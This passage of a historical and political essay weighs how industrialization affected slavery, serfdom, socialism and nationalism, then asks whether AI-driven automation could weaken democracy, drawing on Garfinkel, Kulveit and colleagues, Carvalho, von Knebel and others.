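Meanwhile, industry was expanding slavery. Spinning machines could use far more raw cotton than Britain's existing suppliers could grow, and British cotton imports quadrupled between 1785 and 1805. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which separated the fiber from the seeds, made it profitable to grow a hardy variety of cotton across much of the American South. The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 0.7 million in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Over about fifty years, some 900,000 enslaved people were forced to move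 from the eastern seaboard to the old Southwest, where planters were opening new cotton land.

These numbers alone don't prove that cotton was responsible. Congress banned the import of enslaved people starting in 1808, so most of the later growth came from births, and the free population grew even faster. Prices are better evidence. The price of enslaved people rose even though there were more than five times as many of them in the country, so demand for their labor must have grown faster than their number. As prices rose, owners had more to lose from emancipation and more reason to fight it.

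American industry did later help destroy slavery. The northern states had about nine-tenths of the country's manufacturing when the Civil War began in 1861, which helped them win. Factories made the North stronger, but it took politics to turn a war to preserve the Union into a war against slavery.

### Slave owners' money and Prussian water mills

Williams's other claim, that slavery helped pay for British industry, has held up better. In *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023) used slave owners' compensation claims to work out which parts of Britain had the most wealth from slavery. Those places also had more industry, but they might have prospered anyway. Heblich and colleagues therefore looked for differences in slave wealth caused by weather at sea. Bad weather made voyages from Africa longer, so water ran out, disease spread, and more captives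 died. Traders whose ships met such weather made less money and were more likely to leave the business. As a result, the places their families came from had less slave wealth in 1833, for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

The effects were large. Where slave wealth was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much places typically differ), manufacturing's share of employment was 0.90 standard deviations higher and the number of cotton mills in 1838 was 0.83 standard deviations higher. Heblich and colleagues then used a model of the economy to estimate that slavery raised national income by 3.5 percent, and local income in the places most involved in slavery by more than 40 percent. The national gain equals about ten years' growth at the rate Crafts estimated for the end of the eighteenth century. Slavery's contribution was real, but a Britain 3.5 percent poorer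 would presumably still have industrialized, only later.

In Prussia, industry seems to have helped to free people. Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation*, studied serfs, peasants who owed their lord unpaid work. A lord can force serfs to dig, but it's much harder to force anyone to work carefully or learn a skill. Free workers have a reason to do both, because they keep their wages. In the model, a lord gains from freeing the serfs when

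αF > S − C

Here F is what free workers would produce, S is what serfs produce, C is the cost of feeding the serfs, and α is the share of output that goes to the owner of the mills and machines. In an invented example, α is 40 percent, serfs produce 100 and feeding them costs 20. The lord keeps 80, so he gains from freeing the serfs only if they would then produce more than 200. Lords with a lot of machinery are the most likely to gain, because machinery raises wages, and higher wages draw more effort from free workers.

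Ashraf and colleagues tested this in 261 Prussian counties, using water mills as their measure of early industrial capital because the nobility owned nearly all of them. Counties with one standard deviation more mills per person in 1819 freed serfs 0.24 standard deviations faster between 1821 and 1848. Serfs in those counties also paid their lords less for their freedom. If serfs there had simply been keener to leave, they should have paid more, so the lower price suggests that the lords were more willing to let them go.

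The link between mills and the pace of emancipation shrinks to 0.08 and is no longer statistically significant among counties in the same province, though the link between mills and lower payments remains. Prussia had already ended serfdom in law in 1807, after Napoleon defeated its army, so the study can explain how quickly lords gave up their serfs' labor but not why the state required them to.

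This may be why industry had opposite effects in Prussia and Mississippi. An overseer could weigh each picker's cotton every day and punish anyone who fell short, but that method works much less well for tending a machine. Still, slaveholders also used enslaved workers efficiently in mines, factories and Cuba's modern sugar mills.

Industrialization probably did not cause Britain to end the slave trade in 1807. It may have enabled the mass petitioning against the trade by filling towns like Manchester, and it probably sped up the freeing of some Prussian serfs. In the American South it worked against abolition for seventy years. Abolition is therefore poor evidence for the inference of scale. The growth of cotton slavery is better evidence, because machines in Lancashire worsened the lives of millions of people on another continent.

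### Socialism and the Chartists

Writers invented socialism and millions of people later supported it, and industrialization could have caused one without the other. Charles Fourier, a traveling salesman, published his first plan for ideal communities in 1808, when France had few factories. Other founders knew industry firsthand. Robert Owen managed cotton mills in Scotland, and Friedrich Engels had worked for his family's cotton firm in Manchester before he and Karl Marx published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848.

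E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) is the classic account of how industry created a following for the new ideologies. Thompson argued that a class forms when people with shared experiences come to see their interests as shared with each other and opposed to someone else's. He did not think factories produced this awareness automatically. Between the 1780s and 1832, handloom weavers' earnings collapsed, skilled cloth workers lost their trades to machines, and the government banned trade unions and jailed radicals. Weavers and shoemakers who had little in common at the start came to think of themselves as one class, partly by drawing on ideas they already had, such as the rights of the "free-born Englishman", which were much older than the mills.

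Gareth Stedman Jones gave these older ideas even more weight. In an essay on Chartism in *Languages of Class* (1983), he examined what the Chartists said was wrong with Britain. The six demands in their 1838 charter, which included votes for all men, a secret ballot and pay for members of Parliament, were all political. Their 1842 petition had more than three million signatures. Stedman Jones found that they mostly blamed a corrupt Parliament, which let landlords and financiers tax the poor and pass laws against them. Eighteenth-century radicals had said much the same. If industrial experience had shaped the Chartists' thinking, they should have mainly blamed their employers. But they thought employers were oppressive because employers had the vote and workers didn't.

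Stedman Jones used this to explain why Chartism faded. In the 1840s Parliament brought back an income tax on the better-off, abolished the tariffs on imported grain, and limited working hours in textile mills. These measures made it harder to argue that an unreformed Parliament could never help workers. An explanation based only on hunger would have to attribute the decline to better times.

Critics replied that Stedman Jones had relied too much on speeches and newspapers. Chartism was strongest in industrial districts and during slumps. In the summer of 1842, strikers in Lancashire stopped the mills by pulling the plugs out of the boilers, and many of them demanded both better wages and the Charter. Thompson and Stedman Jones can both be largely right if industrial hardship drew people to Chartism but its doctrine came from an older political tradition.

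William Sewell found something similar in France. *Work and Revolution in France* (1980) follows the language of skilled craftsmen from the guilds of the old monarchy to the revolution of 1848. The guilds had treated each trade as a moral community with duties to its members. The French Revolution abolished the guilds in 1791 and left each worker to bargain alone. After the revolution of 1830, tailors, printers and shoemakers rebuilt the idea of a community of workers in the new language of rights and free association, and by 1848 they were demanding that the state organize labor. Most of these men had never worked in a factory. Cheap, subdivided production certainly put some of them under pressure, but their socialism drew on guild traditions that industrialization was supposed to have made irrelevant.

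Later in the century, factories mattered more. Large workplaces and industrial towns made it easier to run unions and collect party dues. In 1912 the German Social Democrats won about 35 percent of the national vote, but Eugene Debs, the socialist candidate for US president, won about 6 percent that year, although the American industrial economy was larger. The first lasting communist revolution took place in Russia, where most people were peasants.

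Industrialization plausibly contributed to socialist doctrine by giving its founders a subject, and it made a mass following possible by bringing workers together. Whether workers voted for socialists or Republicans depended on many other things, including whether they already had the vote. Two industrial countries could differ in this way in the same year, so the technology alone was not enough to infer the direction of their politics.

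### Nationalism

Nationalism is the belief that each nation should have a state of its own. Ernest Gellner argued in *Nations and Nationalism* (1983) that industrial society creates a need for it. In a farming society, villagers can speak a dialect that nobody understands fifty miles away, because they spend their lives among people who speak it. Industry keeps changing people's jobs. Workers have to move, follow written instructions and deal with strangers, so they all need a general education in a common language. Only a state can provide schooling on that scale, and it has to choose which language to teach in.

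Gellner imagined peasants called Ruritanians who move to the industrial towns of an empire that runs its schools and offices in another language. They can learn the language and assimilate, or they can demand a state where their own language gets them the good jobs. This choice creates nationalists. Educated Ruritanians have the most to gain from a new state, since they would staff its ministries.

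The timing doesn't fit Gellner's theory very well. Greeks rose against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, and most of Spanish America became independent by 1825, long before any of these places had much industry. Gellner's defenders can say that people react to industrialization before it reaches them, for example when an educated minority sees richer neighbors pulling ahead. But in 1821 only Britain had industrialized very far, and it's hard to believe that Greek rebels were responding to British industry.

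Gellner also infers too quickly what people did from what industry needs. Prussia ordered parents to send their children to school in 1763, well before it had factories that needed literate workers. Belgium and Switzerland were among the first countries on the continent to industrialize, and neither has a single national language.

Gellner is more convincing about how nationalism reached ordinary people. In 1863, officials reported that no French was spoken in 8,381 of France's 37,510 communes, the smallest units of local government. Eugen Weber's *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) describes how railways, village schools and military service made people in these places think of themselves as French, mostly after 1870. Some evidence suggests that industry also encouraged schooling. Ashraf and colleagues found that Prussian counties with one standard deviation more water mills in 1819 had school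 enrollment about two percentage points higher in 1864, after allowing for enrollment in 1816. The difference is small, and a government that wanted obedient soldiers would have built schools anyway. Industrialization probably sped up the spread of nationalism, but it didn't cause the doctrine, which Greek rebels and French revolutionaries held without it.

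## Does the comparison hold for AI?

Of the political changes in Garfinkel's chapter, democratization has the strongest link to industrialization, and AI could plausibly undo it. Garfinkel made this case in *Is Democracy a Fad?*, a 2021 blog post predicting that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Democracy has been rare. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until about two hundred years ago nearly all of them were dictatorships.
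2. Industrialization weakened elite resistance to democracy. Factory owners had less to fear from voters than landowners did, and more to fear from angry workers.
3. Full automation would make human labor nearly worthless, so strikes and refusals to fight would no longer hurt anyone in power.
4. Elites would then have little reason to put up with democracy, so it would probably recede.

The first premise doesn't depend on any theory of why democracy spread. A few small Greek states came close to proper democracy for a couple of centuries and then lost it. Other long trends reversed too. Europeans took up witch-hunting in the early sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost stopped by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel concedes that some trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, last much longer, but thinks two centuries of democracy are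 weak evidence about the next ten centuries.

The second premise comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites compare what they would lose by conceding the vote with what they would lose by refusing it. Garfinkel expects full automation to change both. Refusing would become less risky if machines could break up protests better than police can. Conceding would threaten elites more, because in an economy without jobs people would live on either welfare payments or investments. A large, poor majority would want to tax owners whose wealth no longer looked earned, and employers would no longer benefit from paying for schools.

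This applies only to complete automation. When machines take over some jobs, employers often need more people for the rest, which is how average wages could rise through two centuries of mechanization.

Garfinkel therefore accepts that technology can change politics by changing how much elites need ordinary people, but he infers that full automation would reverse industrialization's effect. Industrialization made elites need ordinary people more, and full automation would end that need. Economic change has worked against liberty before. Hunter-gatherer bands tended to be quite equal, but after people took up farming, states emerged, along with social hierarchy and slavery. If that's right, farming and industrialization, the only two revolutionary technologies so far, pushed politics in opposite directions.

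### How likely Garfinkel thinks this is

Garfinkel first gave about an 80 percent chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now. He later lowered this to 65 percent, a figure he called "mostly made-up". Both estimates are conditional on at least a million people still existing and largely governing themselves, so they exclude extinction and futures in which AI systems are in charge. Garfinkel says his main reason for the forecast is that democracy has been so rare, so the automation argument matters less to it than the post's structure suggests.

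One commenter objected to Garfinkel's claim that centuries-long trends "often" reverse. Even if only 5 percent of a very large number of trends reversed, there would be plenty of examples to choose from. The commenter suggested staying closer to 50 percent until someone had compiled a dataset of past trends and counted the reversals. Garfinkel welcomed the idea and proposed starting with well-documented periods. For the late Roman Empire, the dataset would include the rise of Christianity, which lasted, and the worship of the sun god Sol Invictus, which didn't. He warned that historians may overlook short-lived trends, especially in older periods, which would make trends look more durable than they were.

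The objection is a good one, and comments on the post were part of the reason he lowered his estimate. But counting would not settle the question either, because the result depends on which societies are counted. Another commenter pointed out that autocracy is the exception in human history if we include hunter-gatherers. Democracy also looks fairly normal if we count only industrial states. Any forecast therefore has to depend on what caused democracy and whether AI would remove those causes.

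### Decline without a coup

Garfinkel's argument requires an elite that wants to be rid of democracy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming such an elite. They argue that people control institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by doing the work, which gives them influence even when nobody asks their opinion. A state depends on taxpayers, on officials who apply the law with some judgment, and on soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

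AI could replace all of these people one task at a time. Countries that kept humans in these jobs might fall behind their rivals in war and trade, so even a government that valued its citizens' influence would feel pressure to automate. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to know what the law is, and they would lose control along with everyone else. A dataset that scores countries on their elections might not show this loss of control at all.

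Kulveit and colleagues' best real-world evidence is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on taxing its people. Such governments tend to be less responsive to citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while Venezuela had decades of competitive elections before its democracy collapsed. Oil states are also only a partial test of the theory, because even the richest of them needs people to staff its police and army.

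In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) rejects the industrial comparison and describes a more extreme outcome, though the argument still depends on elites needing workers. Industrial machines took over manual tasks, and displaced workers could move into jobs that required more thought. If AI takes those jobs too, workers may have no other jobs to move into. Even a brutal feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and people to grow his food. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make household robots, which then grow the family's food and make its clothes. The family no longer needs workers or customers, and because it buys and sells nothing, the government has no transactions to tax.

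Carvalho thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies, and calls this scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. The colonial comparison is loose, since colonizers arrived from outside with armies, while the owners of AI would begin as citizens under the same laws as everyone else. The evidence on repression is more concrete, as Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress it.

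A literature review by von Knebel (2026), *Tearing at the Seams?*, separates the causes that brought democracy about from those that helped it last, then asks what automation would do to each. It gives five reasons for concern:

- Armies and employers would need the general population less.
- Autocrats could process the mass of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.
- AI could favor whoever had the fewest scruples about using it.
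- Automated forces could protect dictators from coups.
- Inequality could rise, giving elites more to lose from elections.

From these, von Knebel derives two main pathways to autocracy. In the economic pathway, elites stop needing workers and have more wealth to protect from voters. In the military pathway, they stop needing soldiers and can put down revolts easily. The review considers mass armies a more likely cause of democratization than fear of revolt, partly because heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. It also mentions that AI could keep governments afraid of their citizens if autonomous weapons became cheap enough for rebels to own.

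The review concludes that democracy depends on what elites need, but its method made that conclusion likely. It mostly leaves out a country's experience of political pluralism and whether its neighbors are democracies, partly because these are hard for anyone to change. It also concentrates on transitions that rulers started or helped along. Garfinkel, Carvalho and von Knebel all draw on Acemoglu and Robinson, so their agreement isn't three independent pieces of evidence.

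### Voters who already have the vote

The best reply to all these arguments is that workers in 1800 had to win the vote, while citizens of today's democracies already have it. The earlier example with invented numbers, in which the elite has a yearly income of 100, shows why this matters.

| Yearly cost to the elite (invented numbers) | After industrialization | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
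| Taxes in a democracy | 30 | 60 |
| Ruling by force | 35 | 3 |

After industrialization, overthrowing democracy would be a bad deal even if a coup were certain to succeed, because ruling by force costs more than paying the taxes. After full automation, an elite that had never conceded the vote would happily keep power at a cost of 3. But an elite in an existing democracy has to seize power first. Suppose it loses its whole income if it fails, and the chance of success is p. It gains from trying only if

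3p + 100(1 − p) < 60

so p has to be more than about 41 percent. Existing voting rights therefore protect people as long as a coup would probably fail, and that depends heavily on who controls the machines that do the work of police and soldiers.

Another of Garfinkel's commenters argued that established democracies are fairly resilient because parties, courts and armies adapt to democracy. Garfinkel doubted that this resilience could sustain democracy for centuries after the conditions that produced it had gone. The record is mixed. According to *Why Democracies Survive*, nearly two-thirds of the world's democracies fell to dictators or occupying armies in roughly the two decades after the early 1920s, though many of them were very young. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older theories of democratic stability implied a risk of backsliding even in the United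 States.

Voters can respond before full automation, however. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, describes how Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.) Striking American dockworkers failed to get a total ban on automated cranes, gates and trucks, but won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups won by stopping work, a power that full automation would take away. Workers who want lasting protection therefore have good reason to get it while employers still need them.

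Governments have their own reason to act, because mass unemployment would sharply reduce their revenue just as more people needed help. Taxes on employment supplied about 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. Taxing capital could replace some of the lost revenue. Dorrell cites an estimate by Acemoglu that US taxes add about 25 percent to the cost of labor but only 5 percent to the cost of capital such as software and equipment. Raising the tax on equipment would also slow automation. But owners can move capital abroad, and a government that depended on taxes from a few AI companies might start to listen mainly to them.

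Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils, to represent ordinary citizens' interests directly against a narrow elite. Legislators chosen this way would know less about governing, but Carvalho expects human expertise to matter less once AI can supply it.

All of this assumes that voters know what they want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a model in which elites need public support for their policies but can pay to change public opinion. An elite that may want a different policy next year benefits from a nearly even split in public opinion, because it can then change the majority by persuading only a few people. AI makes persuasion cheaper, so elites move the public toward such a split faster. Competition between elites can reverse this, since an elite in power may prefer a united public that its rivals can't easily win over. The model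 describes how people could keep the vote while losing some of its protection, though it isn't evidence that this is happening.

### Labor and the pace of change

American workers still receive a large part of the economy's income. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labor's share of US output has been around 60 percent for over a century. Employees' pay and benefits, a narrower measure, have made up a little over half of gross domestic income in recent years.

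Even if labor's share of income fell, that would not show that AI was the cause. Carvalho, who thinks the share has dropped dramatically over the past fifty years, blames offshoring and weaker unions. Total pay can also rise while labor's share falls, if profits rise faster. And a low share doesn't mean that elites can do without workers. Labor's share also fell in Britain during early industrialization, yet many working men got the vote in the following decades. Garfinkel's premise is about what would happen if everyone stayed home from work, and employers presumably still need their staff if they spend about half of national income on them.

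Garfinkel cited a survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to be able to do everything people can within about a century and a half. More recent forecasts put large changes much sooner. Carvalho wrote in January 2025 that people anticipated AGI in under five years, and von Knebel considers large-scale automation particularly likely in the next five to ten years.

But a job that AI can automate won't necessarily be automated soon. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, though they think the speed of that transformation will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. AI might find new drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a safe way to shorten them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued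 in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption in safety-critical fields lags invention by decades.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

Slow adoption would give voters time to use the power they still have. It would also challenge scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, which, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. It would do little to refute Garfinkel's forecast, which covers a thousand years.

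But the delays may be shortest where they matter most for democracy. A hospital needs a regulator's approval to try a new treatment, while a government that wants to watch protesters can often approve its own purchase of surveillance technology. The Chinese local governments in Carvalho's example adopted facial recognition without a decades-long delay. Kapoor and colleagues describe institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. A good first reform would be to ensure that courts can stop the police from using a new tool.

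Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi question the idea of a coming break more fundamentally. Their *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) treats AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago. They call AI a social technology, a way of reorganizing relationships among people, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy. Each of these works by simplifying. A price reduces everything about how a product was made to one number, and a census reduces millions of lives to a few categories. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, simplify enormous collections of writing.

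Such simplifications affect who has power. A statistical model trained to do well on average does worse on rare cases, so a welfare office that relied on one might fail people in the most unusual circumstances. Farrell and Shalizi also emphasize that the Industrial Revolution depended on new forms of organization as well as new machines. This supports the inference of scale, because AI could greatly affect politics by changing how governments understand their citizens, even if most people keep their jobs. But Farrell and Shalizi regard predictions about AGI as a kind of myth, so they don't say what would happen to democracy if machines did replace most labor, and calling AI a social technology doesn't tell us how much work it will be able to do.

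### Leo XIV and *Rerum Novarum*

The Catholic Church has also compared AI to industrialization. In May 2025, two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) addressed workers' conditions during the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now offered its social teaching in response to another industrial revolution and to developments in AI, which posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labor. In a message to a conference on AI in Rome that June, he wrote that people should judge AI by how it affects the development of the whole person and of society.

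*Rerum Novarum* rejected socialism and defended private property, but also called for fair wages and supported workers' associations. It appeared 115 years after Boulton and Watt's first commercial engines. The Church responded much sooner to AI, partly because it already had a doctrine to adapt, much as the Chartists adapted older complaints about Parliament.

Catholic social doctrine may need more adapting if AI replaces most labor. In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII argued that owners and workers should cooperate because "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital". Full automation would let capital do without labor. The encyclical's other argument, that workers have a dignity their employers must respect, would still apply, but owners would no longer have a selfish reason to accept it.
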